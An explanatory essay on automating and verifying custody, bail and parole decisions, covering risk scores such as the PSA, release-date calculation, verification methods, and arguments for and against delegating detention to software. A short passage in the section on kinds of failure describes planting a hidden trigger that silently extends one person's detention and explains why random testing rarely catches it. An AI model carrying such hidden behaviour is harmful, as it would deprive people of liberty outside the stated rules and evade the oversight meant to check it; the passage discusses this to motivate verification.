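# What Should Be Verified Before Automated Systems Decide Who Is Detained and Who Is Released

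## Decisions about custody and release, and how far they are automated

A custody or release decision is an official decision to detain a person, keep them detained or free them. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides bail, meaning whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. The terms may include a deposit of money (cash bail) or monitoring. If the judge imposes a prison term after a conviction, prison staff calculate the day it ends, subtracting time already spent in jail and any reductions the law allows. In many places, a parole board can free a prisoner before that day if its members think the risk is acceptable. Immigration agencies also detain people, outside the criminal courts, while deciding whether to deport them or while arranging the deportation.

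An order to release someone does not always free them. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score*, a study of bail decisions in Utah, that a defendant who owes no cash bail may still stay in jail because the arrest broke the terms of an earlier release, immigration officers want to start deportation, or the person needs detoxification or a psychiatric evaluation.

Software has a part in most of these decisions, and most of it is simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), the US Department of Justice reviewed the use of AI in bail, sentencing, parole and early release, under a definition that excluded no system for being too simple. It found mainly conventional statistics such as regression, a formula that weights a few facts about a person and combines them. The department expected the mix of systems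 to change, since agencies had begun to deploy generative systems, which write text. How a program's output is used is therefore a better guide to its power than whether it is called AI.

### Four degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, software prepares documents that a person then uses to make the decision. In Britain, for example, Justice Transcribe transcribes and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. The UK Ministry of Justice reports in its *AI Action Plan Explorer* that over 12,000 officers used the tool in over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026. The ministry has also given a similar tool to judges across the immigration and asylum tribunal, and is piloting another that drafts interview notes for pre-sentence reports.

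The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes Justice Transcribe as a note-taking tool that might save probation officers about 450,000 hours a year. It does so in the summary of its case study, *Productivity improvement* (2026), and in its press release, *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities for improving public sector productivity* (2026), neither of which mentions early release. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, however, reported in October 2026 that British authorities were using AI to drive an early-release scheme under which 1,350 people had already left prison and about 4,500 were to leave in all. The newspaper attributed to the watchdog a finding that the tool was speeding up probation decisions in that process. Officers who supervise the released prisoners presumably use the tool, since every officer has it, but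 neither watchdog document describes it as helping to choose who is released.

The tool can still do harm, because an error in a summary can carry over into a later decision about a person's freedom. The ministry's usage figures are little help in judging this risk. In *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), the ministry assumed a saving of ten minutes a meeting, multiplied it by 1.2 million meetings to get 200,000 hours, and warned that the estimate took no account of the quality of the summaries.

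At the next level of automation, software calculates a date or checks whether a date has arrived. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that builds software for prison and probation agencies, offers tools that help staff find people who are eligible for release. Under the English scheme, as The National describes it, a prisoner leaves after a third of the sentence, may wear an electronic tag until three fifths of it has passed, and has no active supervision in the last third. For a 900-day sentence, these points fall on days 300, 540 and 600. Exclusions, credits and overlapping sentences complicate the calculation, and errors in software that calculates release dates have kept some people in prison too long and let others out too early.

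Software can also recommend an outcome that an official may accept or reject. It bases the recommendation on an estimate about the person, usually a risk score (a number or category for how likely they are to reoffend or miss court if released). A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use at the bail stage, works this way. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has had a comparable tool for immigration custody.

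At the highest degree of automation, the software makes the decision. In Louisiana, a moderate result from a risk score called TIGER automatically took away one prisoner's right to apply for parole, according to *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg that relays an investigation by the US newsroom ProPublica. Below, "delegation" means giving software the final decision on custody or release, whether in law or only in practice.

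The words "in practice" matter because agencies tend to describe their software as advisory. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes how the UK Home Office used a tool between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and scrutinised those in the higher levels more closely. When two campaign groups went to court, the Home Office said it used the tool only to allocate applications, not to decide them. It dropped the tool before the case was heard. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and under the official guidelines human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It treated the agency's scoring as an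 automated decision in itself because the score played a "determining role" in whether a bank granted credit. By that test, a judge who always follows a recommendation has delegated the decision, even if the statute says the judge makes it.

A system can also be limited to automating favorable decisions. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate automated positive decisions on family immigration and citizenship applications, and sends the rest to a caseworker. Those cases did not involve detention, but the same design could easily be used for it. A program could release everyone who plainly qualifies and leave every decision to detain to a judge. An error by the program would then either release someone too soon or send a human a case that did not need review.

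### The Public Safety Assessment

The PSA is a useful running example because its design is public and simple enough to follow by hand. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of US jurisdictions now give it to judges. According to Imai and colleagues, it calculates three scores from the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Two of the scores run from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court and the other for the risk of new criminal activity. The third is a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity.

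The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own table, called a Decision Making Framework, to turn them into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant identical scores but opposite recommendations. Researchers can test the scores' predictions against what defendants later do, but data cannot show that a table is correct, because it expresses a local view about how much risk justifies how much detention.

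In the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge makes the first decision from files alone, with no hearing and no argument from either side. The file holds the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge looks up. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also received the PSA report, with the scores, the nine inputs, the events behind them and the recommendation. The PSA does not make the decision, and judges often overrode its recommendation. Even with the report, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases.

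Its scores also have a built-in limit: they estimate what will happen if the court does not intervene, but not what bail or detention would change. This is the main complaint of Imai and colleagues. A defendant who is dangerous at home but harmless under supervision can have the same score as one whose chance of rearrest is the same either way. The labels can also differ from what is measured. In the Utah study, "new criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for an offence that can lead to jail, which depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does.

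### Michigan's classification pilot

Prisons use similar predictions on people whose detention is not in question. The Michigan Department of Corrections is due to begin piloting a new classification system, built with Recidiviz, at selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reproduces the department's announcement, which concerns security levels, not parole. Michigan has about 32,000 prisoners and sorts its general population into Levels I, II, IV and V, which determine how freely prisoners move, how closely staff watch them and what they may do each day. The new system will use continuously updated data, while the current one relies on information that staff collect on a schedule.

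The department expects the new tool to predict future violence about 30% more accurately than the present system. As Cartwright notes, the department has not explained how it calculated that figure, and "30% more accurate" could mean several things. If the present system identifies 50 of every 100 prisoners who go on to be violent, the new one might identify 65. Or it might raise fewer false alarms, or do better on a statistical index that has no simple meaning for an individual prisoner. The department also has not announced which data the tool uses or whether staff can override its result. It does not call the tool AI, although Recidiviz uses the term for its wider platform.

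The pilot does not use a score to close off parole, as Louisiana does, but it could still affect release indirectly. Prisoners at lower levels may get more vocational training and higher education, and a parole board may count those in a prisoner's favour. Since 2019, the UK Ministry of Justice has given all its prisons a similar tool, which uses age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year.

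### What it means to verify a release rule

"Verified" has a narrower meaning in computing than in ordinary speech. For example, suppose a prisoner must be released after serving one third of the sentence, counting days spent in jail before trial, unless the offence is on an excluded list.

A lawyer could work with that sentence, but a programmer could not yet. A third of 100 days is 33⅓, so somebody has to choose between 33 and 34. Somebody also has to say what happens to a prisoner who had spent more than a third of the term in jail by the day of sentencing. A specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do, settles such points. Write *S* for the sentence in days, *J* for the days already spent in jail, and ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up. One possible specification is:

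- offence not on the list: days left = max(0, ⌈*S*/3⌉ − *J*)
- offence on the list: days left = max(0, *S* − *J*)

A prisoner with a 100-day sentence who has already spent 10 days in jail, and whose offence is not on the list, has 34 − 10 = 24 days left to serve.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that the specification, or a prediction, fits the purpose and the people it is used on. If the statute requires rounding in the prisoner's favour, the right answer is 23 days, and a program that returns 24 as specified passes verification but fails validation. For a risk score, validation includes checking that the predictions hold in the county where judges rely on them, because defendants there may differ from those in the original data.

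One of several ways to verify a program is dynamic testing, which means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results, such as entering 100 and 10 and checking that the output is 24. With sentences of up to twenty years, this toy rule has roughly 107 million combinations of inputs, and a computer could try them all. Real sentencing law has far more inputs, so testers can try only a sample, and passing shows only that the program handled those cases correctly.

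Static analysis means examining the code without running it, usually with the help of another program. It might show that the code loads the excluded list but never uses it, or that the result depends on the prisoner's surname, which is not in the specification.

A formal proof is a machine-checked mathematical argument that the program meets the specification on every input the specification covers. Here the proof would split into cases (offence on the list or off it, *J* above or below the threshold) and show that the code and the formula agree in each, including combinations no tester would have thought of. However, it would leave the rounding error in place and establish that the program returns 24.

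### Three kinds of failure

If software causes a prisoner to be held a month too long, the reason may be a bad prediction, a mistake in the software, or behavior that somebody secretly built into it.

Predictions can be wrong even when the system works as designed. In the part of the Utah trial where judges did not see the PSA, 9.8% of the defendants whom both the judge and the PSA would have released without cash bail were rearrested within two years, though no component had malfunctioned. A score only estimates likelihood, so some people rated low-risk will be rearrested, and some rated high-risk would not have been if released. Inspecting the code will not find these errors, though better data may reduce them.

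A mistake in the code is an unintended departure from the rule, such as forgetting to subtract the days spent in jail. Testing and proof handle these mistakes better than other kinds of failure if the specification is good, because there is a right answer to compare with the program's output.

Malicious behaviour is behaviour that someone deliberately put into a system and that its stated rules do not allow. For example, an employee, a contractor or an intruder could add a line that extends detention by 30 days for one particular case number. That number would be a hidden trigger, a rare input that sets off the behaviour and is known to whoever planted it. If case numbers have nine digits, a million tests on random numbers have about one chance in a thousand of hitting it. Sabotage can be harder to find by testing than an ordinary mistake, because a saboteur can deliberately choose the input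 that testers are least likely to try.

### Three views, and where they part

People hold broadly three views on delegating custody and release decisions to a machine: that it should decide, that it should never decide, and that it should decide only what somebody has verified.

The case for letting software decide depends on software doing better than judges, or than judges advised by software. This is hard to establish because courts can see how people behave on release only if they release them, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Some people who oppose ever delegating the decision dispute the software's accuracy. Others hold that a person facing detention is owed a human decision-maker however accurate the software is, and evidence about error rates will not change their minds.

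The view that delegation should wait for verification depends on what verification can establish. Can anyone show that a program applies sentencing law correctly when the law is ambiguous? Can analysis rule out a hidden trigger, not only in a few hundred lines of code but also in a model that has learned its behaviour from data? Verifying a program does not by itself establish procedural regularity, meaning that every case was decided by the same rule, fixed in advance, because an agency may verify one program and run another. Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer may well differ between a program that can only order release and one that can keep people detained.

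## The case for letting a machine decide

Bail and parole decisions depend heavily on a forecast of what a person will do if released. Supporters of delegation argue that judges and parole boards forecast inconsistently, give striking facts too much weight, and have more to fear from a bad release than from a needless detention. They say a fixed rule avoids these faults, works faster, and can be inspected in a way that a mind cannot. If so, letting an official overrule the rule may bring the faults back, which is a reason to let the rule decide and not just advise. Few people defend this whole argument for custody decisions, since its parts come from different writers, some of whom stop well short of the conclusion.

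### Like cases, different judges

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, distinguishes bias from noise, or unwanted variability in judgments. Suppose ten judges read the same file on a defendant who ought to go free. If all ten detain him, they share a bias. If five detain him and five release him, their decisions are noisy, and his freedom depends on which judge is on duty. A program that applies a fixed rule has no noise because it always gives the same answer to the same file. We need no data to establish this, but it doesn't make the answer right, since a rule that detained everybody would also have no noise.

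To measure noise directly, researchers have to give many judges the same case. *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, quotes a passage about a 1981 study that gave 208 federal judges the same 16 invented cases. Real courts do not assign one defendant to two judges, so studies of actual decisions compare similar cases.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Each magistrate chose between a personal bond, which frees the defendant on a promise to return, and a bond secured with money. Matched pairs of similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Some of the disagreement may have been justified because the matched cases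 were not identical. But that applies to both figures, and the gap between them suggests that the choice of magistrate matters a good deal.

The study also tested whether a short rule could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. Each rule was a decision tree, a flow chart that reaches a decision after at most five simple questions about things such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree matched at least 85% of the decisions.

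The 85% figure overstates how well the trees predict magistrates' decisions. The researchers had already removed about 18% of the cases because no good tree for that magistrate predicted them. If those cases count as misses, the figure falls to roughly 70%. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule of "always refuse" would match most decisions without explaining any of them. On a fairer measure, which gives the two outcomes equal weight, the trees for three of the magistrates scored 93%, 82% and 75%.

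The researchers read 100 of the removed cases and found in every one an error on a form, information from outside the county, or a detail missing from the database. Two defendants faced the same class of charge for family assault, but only one got a personal bond, because the other's attack was much more violent. A rule based on the recorded charge would have treated them alike.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, expresses the trade-off compactly. *X* stands for the recorded facts, *U* for relevant facts that no database holds, and ε for distractions such as the judge's fatigue. The machine's forecast is *f*(*X*), while the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, ε). Replacing the judge removes both ε and *U*. This improves the forecast only if the distractions, together with any mistakes judges make in weighing *X*, do more harm than the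 extra facts do good.

Harris County also has no single rule for a program to copy. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the rules fitted to two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases, so somebody would have to choose between them. Manchanda and colleagues do not argue for replacing judges. They think people will always have to step in when the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual. However, the county does apply an automatic rule to less serious misdemeanours. Under a court-approved settlement, people arrested for these must be released promptly on a standard bond, with no discretion.

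### Striking facts and the fear of blame

In a lecture on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), Sunstein argues that judges make systematic mistakes as well as noisy ones. They treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious, which he calls Current Offense Bias. He also cites work by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that judges are more likely to release people who look well groomed or heavy-faced in police photographs, even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. The evidence on current charges comes from comparing judges with an algorithm for New York City bail cases, which its designers estimate could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people. Sunstein says that even where algorithms do better across a large population, their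 advantage is usually small, and their predictions do not establish what any particular person will do.

*Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Sunstein, 2019) describes the overweighting of the current charge as related to availability bias, in which people misjudge probability because they rely on whatever comes most easily to mind. Overweighting the charge is a mistake only if the purpose is to predict. An official who thinks a grave charge justifies detention for some other reason is not forecasting badly, though the law may not allow that reason.

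Fear of blame could also push decisions toward detention. If a board releases someone who then kills, everyone learns of the mistake, but no event can reveal that a detained person would have harmed nobody. An official who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to detain in doubtful cases. Fear of blame doesn't affect a program, but it can affect the agency that sets the program's cut-off, which could set it low so that more people are detained. Delegation may so only move the fear to a different office, though its effect would at least be visible in the number chosen as the cut-off.

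### What a risk ranking would have changed in New York

The most detailed evidence for this part of the case comes from parole. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) compares the New York State Parole Board's decisions with decisions based on risk alone. New York had amended its law in 2011 to make the board concentrate on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. Critics said the board still based its decisions on the original crime and was understaffed. Some commissioners had caseloads of more than 1,000.

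Between 2012 and 2015 the board granted parole at about one hearing in five. Laqueur and Copus used data on 4,168 men it had released to build two models, one predicting any arrest within three years and the other predicting arrest for a violent felony. The models used 91 facts about each man, including his age, sentence, arrest history and race. Each combined several standard statistical methods, giving most weight to those that best predicted cases held back from the training data. Given one man who was later arrested and one who was not, the model for any arrest rated the arrested man as riskier 79% of the time. For violent felonies the figure was 72%. The researchers then ranked everyone the board had considered by predicted risk, and estimated what would have happened if it had released the people with the lowest risk.

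The obvious weakness is selective labels, because the board may have refused other men over something alarming that the data did not record. Laqueur and Copus checked for this in several ways:

- They followed 6,784 people whom the board had refused and who left prison when their sentences expired. The model was about right on arrests overall, but it predicted that 9% would face arrest for a violent felony, and 11.7% did.
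- In 2017 the board released 31% of applicants, probably including many it would once have refused. The model predicted that 15% of those released would be arrested within a year, and the true figure was 17.6%. If the additional releases explain the whole gap, those people were about 50% riskier than predicted.
- Among people who had a second hearing after a refusal, 24% won release, against a predicted 20%. If hidden facts had weighed heavily against them, the rate should have been lower than predicted.

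Since the first two checks showed some underestimation, the researchers repeated their calculations on the assumption that everyone refused parole was up to twice as risky as the model said. For 2015 they estimated:

| | Actual | Ranking, if predictions are right | Ranking, if those refused are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share released, with arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest within three years, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
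| Violent felony arrest within three years, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Even on the cautious estimate, releases would have more than doubled, and the board could have eliminated racial disparities in release rates while keeping almost all of that increase. The potential increase was smaller by 2018, when the board was releasing 43%, but on the cautious assumption a ranking would still have allowed almost 50% more releases.

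These are arrest rates among the people released, not numbers of arrests. Of every 100 applicants in 2015, the board released 20, and about seven of those would be arrested within three years. If it had released 49 and the arrest rate were the same, about 16 would be. Many of the extra people would have left prison later anyway, so some of those arrests would happen sooner rather than add to the total. Even so, the study does not support a promise of "no more arrests."

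The study is also stronger as a criticism of the board than as an argument for software. Laqueur and Copus estimate that if the board had released everyone, the three-year arrest rate would have risen only from 31% to 35%, and the rate for violent crimes from 6.9% to 8%. A legislature could get most of the additional releases without a model by abolishing discretionary parole and freeing people at their minimum term. A ranking is useful mainly to a state that wants to keep some people in prison and choose them more accurately.

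Among people the board released, only about 1% of those convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, against almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. This suggests that the board was far stricter with murderers than their risk justified. Laqueur and Copus think the board was pursuing retribution, protecting itself from a political backlash, or both, and they cannot rule out that it was just bad at judging risk. The reason matters because a machine might correct for fear of a backlash or poor forecasting, but a risk model leaves out retribution, which some people want parole to serve. Laqueur and Copus do not recommend using their own model to decide cases.

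### What outsiders can inspect

Kentucky's bail score from 2011 to 2013, reprinted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, is a good example of a rule that people can inspect. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. A charge in one of the three most serious felony classes added 1, the lack of a settled and verified local address added 2, and the lack of verified means of support added 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with only the last three factors scored 4 and was low-risk, but a pending case would raise the score to 11, which was moderate. Anyone can see that a pending case counted seven times as much as a serious felony charge and object to it, whereas a judge may use equally questionable weights without being aware of them.

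Being able to inspect an algorithm matters most for detecting discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that the law forbids discrimination, but human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often cannot tell whether it has happened. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the data, the outcome its designers chose to predict, and the weights. They can also change one fact in each file, such as the defendant's race, and run the algorithm again, which nobody can do with a magistrate. In Harris County, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful variables for predicting the decisions of 12 of the 21 magistrates. Finding this out took a statistical model of several years of decisions, and the result still does not show that any magistrate took race into account.

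The same group is less optimistic about current practice. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) accepts that algorithms as currently used can increase the risk of discrimination, and that making discrimination easier to detect will require changes to law and regulation.

### Volokh's output test

Judges who decide custody apply law, find facts and give reasons, as well as make forecasts. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that a machine could in principle do all of this, and that people should assess it by its output rather than its process. He proposes having a program and, say, ten human judges write opinions in the same cases, which a panel of experts would rate without knowing who wrote which. He would accept the program as an adequate substitute if it did at least as well as the average human judge. He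 doesn't require it to match the best judge, because most litigants don't get the best judge. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, likewise argue that software should be compared with human decision-making rather than with perfection, though they want officials to make that comparison case by case.

For questions of law, Volokh would have the panel decide which opinion persuades them, so that nobody has to agree beforehand on the correct answer. The program would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and issue the one it estimated to be most persuasive. For questions of fact, he proposes a different test that uses recorded testimony in cases where the organisers already know the truth.

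He would introduce such a program gradually, first having it write drafts for human judges. If the judges rarely had to change the drafts, he would let the program decide cases itself, since a human who signs off on reliable work adds delay and perhaps prejudice. Whether this holds for risk scores is an open question. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) says that overrides may add useful private information or may reintroduce human mistakes.

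Volokh's argument is hard to apply to the software that courts and prisons use now. He thinks an AI judge would have to explain its decisions to be credible, but a risk score is a number with no explanation. Persuading retired judges is also a poor test of a forecast, because they might well be persuaded by an opinion that emphasized the same striking facts that mislead serving judges. His test for fact-finding is more suitable, but it requires knowing the truth, and nobody knows what a detained person would have done if free.

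Some critics reject the test itself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's ruling would rest on correlations in legal texts rather than the kind of reasons that make a ruling valid. Volokh himself worries most about hacking and about litigants who exploit glitches. A contest over a few dozen cases would offer little protection against these risks, since a program with a hidden trigger could win it.

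### One error in thousands of cases

Manchanda and colleagues argue that an algorithm is much easier to fix than a judge, even though its mistakes affect everyone it processes rather than the people in one courtroom. Judges' errors come to light through appeals, one case at a time, and appeal courts usually defer to the original decision. A correction to a program can apply to every later case. Errors by different judges also don't cancel out. If one judge wrongly detains a defendant and another wrongly releases one, the detention rate looks right, but both decisions are wrong.

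This reply works where somebody notices the error. A wrongful release may lead to an arrest, but no similar event reveals a wrongful detention, so a rule that exaggerated the risk of some group could keep doing so for years. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination in this way, through their inputs or what they predict. A fixed rule also removes the second chance that noise provides. In New York, about a quarter of the people who were refused parole and had another hearing in the study period won release. Under a rule that relied on facts they could not change, such as their criminal record, many would have been refused again.

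### Rules that the public cannot read

The argument that a machine's rule can be inspected fails if the rule is secret. New York's parole board adopted COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the company behind it provides only limited documentation. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the score found that something close to a simple weighted sum would reproduce it.

Manchanda and colleagues see this as an argument against secrecy, not against algorithms. They say that most risk tools in criminal justice are already transparent and that agencies should use only transparent ones. They also suggest that the long dispute over whether COMPAS is fair might never have arisen if judges and lawyers had known that it depended mostly on age and criminal history. In their view, nobody has shown that secret or complicated models predict better in this field than simple ones,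 so agencies need not give up much accuracy by using published models.

The reply is convincing, but it supports delegating decisions only to rules that the public can read, which for now excludes tools like Michigan's new classification system. An agency that relies on a secret score may treat prisoners consistently, but neither they nor their lawyers can check whether it treats them correctly.

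## The case against letting a machine decide

Some objections to letting a program decide who is detained or released concern how the state may treat a person it wants to lock up. They would apply even if the program's rule were published, the program were proven to follow it, and it predicted reoffending better than any judge.

### A hearing before someone who can be persuaded

Many opponents hold that a person facing detention should be able to argue their case to someone who could be persuaded. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington (2021) notes that the state's courts are supposed to consider a defendant's family ties, volunteer work and reputation, and whether anyone will vouch for them. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses only age and criminal history. If a defendant's employer has promised to drive him to court, he can tell a judge, but the promise will not change his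 score.

A hearing lets defendants raise things they may know that the file leaves out, and listening to them shows respect even if the result stays the same. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that the case for replacing flawed human judgment with machines overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, considers access to a human judge and lawyer essential to judicial independence, according to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*.

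The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the most thorough sceptical answer in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that human decisions are more respectful. An untrained defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. It can also be humiliating to have a powerful stranger, who may have taken a dislike to you, judge your flaws in public, and a machine might spare people that. Some defendants want a human because they hope for mercy, but Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right because it is discretionary. He admits he has no complete reply to those who think the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation, and says only that he does not find the idea compelling.

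Huq is probably right that some people would prefer to have a machine decide. That is a reason to let defendants waive a hearing, but it doesn't justify abolishing hearings for those who want one.

Huq illustrates the problem of missing information with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because a conscientious official looked into it. But Huq argues that a right of review would also be open to people the program had classified correctly. People with money and know-how would be most likely to use it, and the reviewer could not reliably tell true stories from false ones. In a bail case, reversing a correct decision to detain could lead to a violent crime. He also points to federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from fixed guidelines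 from 2005 onwards. Differences between judges then grew sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions.

Huq wants to judge a system by its overall mix of errors, but that judgment depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Suppose a program orders detention for 100 people and is wrong about 10 of them. A reviewer frees 8 of those 10, but also frees 12 of the 90 who should have stayed in custody. The number of mistakes rises from 10 to 14, which is Huq's point. But if a wrongful detention counts as twice as bad as a wrongful release, the harm falls from 20 units to 16, and the review was worthwhile.

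Huq also argues that new facts are often irrelevant because the law has already fixed which facts count. This is convincing for release dates, where a prisoner can argue only that the record is wrong, for example that it shows 10 days in jail when he served 40. Huq extends the point to vaguer standards such as dangerousness, because deciding thousands of cases may produce informal rules that cover nearly every fact anyone could raise. Harris County's bail decisions suggest otherwise, since the hard-to-predict cases that Manchanda and colleagues read all involved faulty or missing information. These cases show that a fixed list misses many facts, though not that magistrates used the extra facts well.

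Real hearings often fall short of the ideal too. A Washington task force quoted by the ACLU of Washington found that judges often have very little information when they decide on bail. In the Utah counties that use the PSA, the first decision involves no hearing. A right to be heard would therefore require changes even in courts that use no software. Developers might also be able to build a program that reads written submissions and responds to new facts. This would help defendants who have information to add, but not those who believe a person should listen to them.

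### What a score can show about one person

Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match what happens, and it gives 100 defendants a 40% chance of reoffending. If the court releases them all, 40 will reoffend, but the score doesn't show which 40. Detaining all 100 to prevent those offences would also take away the liberty of 60 people who would not have reoffended.

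More information can reduce the problem. Suppose an extra fact divides the 100 into two groups of 50, with 30 future reoffenders in one and 10 in the other. Detaining only the first group cuts needless detentions from 60 to 20, but releases 10 people who will reoffend. The court still can't tell which 20 of the 50 it is detaining needlessly. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that risk tools label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high. This criticism applies to everyone in the original group, since each is more likely than not to stay out of trouble.

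Defenders of scores reply that judges also reason from groups. A magistrate who expects a man to miss court because he has missed it three times before is relying on what other people with such records have done. Hearings don't remove the problem either. Laqueur and Copus followed people released from prison in New York after being refused parole, and only about 12 in 100 were arrested for a violent felony. If the parole board's only aim was to prevent such arrests, it kept the other 88 in prison needlessly.

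Huq accepts that group evidence can be inadequate for deciding what someone has already done. He imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, only the friend's belief would have been different. Similarly, if courts punished people on statistics alone, they would punish them whatever they did, and the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. But bail and parole decisions are predictions, and Huq sees no obvious objection to using group evidence for those. Governments already rely on it when they require seat belts and vaccinations.

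The comparison with seat belts is weak, since a belt barely burdens its wearer and everyone has to wear one, while detention takes a great deal from a few people. Still, Huq and the defenders of scores are right that the objection doesn't distinguish software from judges. A judge may hear that the defendant threatened a witness last night, which is evidence about him in particular, but a program could use that evidence too. The remaining question is how high a probability must be before the state may detain someone, which is a moral choice whether a judge or a program makes the prediction.

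### Detention for conduct that has not happened

Fair Trials, an international organisation that campaigns for fair criminal justice, examined European systems in its report *Automating Injustice*. The report argues that predictive tools treat people as criminals before they have done what the tools predict. It concludes that the very purpose of these tools is to undermine the presumption of innocence.

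Fair Trials acknowledges in its report that the law may not support its moral argument. The presumption of innocence generally protects people who already face a criminal charge, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that it usually does not cover measures taken before a charge, though some of the court's decisions suggest a broader principle.

A judge who refuses bail because a defendant seems dangerous is also detaining him for something he hasn't done, so anyone who accepts the objection should oppose all preventive detention, with or without software. The objection is strongest at the bail stage, when no court has convicted the defendant. It is weaker for parole, because the prisoner is serving a sentence a court has already imposed, and it doesn't apply to a program that only counts days.

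Software could still make preventive detention more common. Huq accepts that purely automated decisions make it cheaper for the state to use its powers, and that requiring a human decision can limit that use. He thinks other limits would work better than a right that individuals must enforce one by one.

Fair Trials also objects to many of the facts that these tools use. The Catalan justice department's RisCanvi tool factors in a person's "criminal or antisocial friends" and family criminal history. ProKid, which Dutch police use to assess children, factors in whether the people a child lives with have been suspects, victims or witnesses. Louisiana's TIGER score relies on facts about a prisoner's own past that no effort in prison can change.

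These inputs may predict reoffending well and still be unfair. They also weaken a prisoner's incentive to take a course or get treatment, because neither will improve the score. A prisoner surely has an interest in being able to earn release, although Huq regards deterrence as the state's interest and not the individual's.

Human decision-makers also rely on facts that prisoners cannot change. New York's board seems to have given great weight to the original crime. It is also hard to separate what people choose from what happens to them, since a conviction may reflect both a person's choices and where the police patrol. Software has an advantage here because its designers can ensure that it never receives a particular fact, though leaving that fact out may make the predictions less accurate.

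### Who answers for the outcome

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched his old driving licence photo to footage of a robbery. He spent the night in a cell and went free only after an officer admitted that "the computer must have gotten it wrong." Erica Bryant (2026) describes the case in *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards*, written for the Vera Institute of Justice, a US organisation that campaigns against mass incarceration.

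The officers who relied on the match can still be held responsible, because the software did not order the arrest. It would be harder to hold anyone responsible if the software made the decision. The supplier could say that it delivered what the contract required, the agency that it followed the program, and the judge that she had no control over the decision.

Fair Trials says accountability also requires giving the person facing detention reasons they can contest. Companies keep some programs secret, and even experts cannot interpret some machine-learning models. Fair Trials therefore wants officials to explain in writing how a system influenced their decision in each case.

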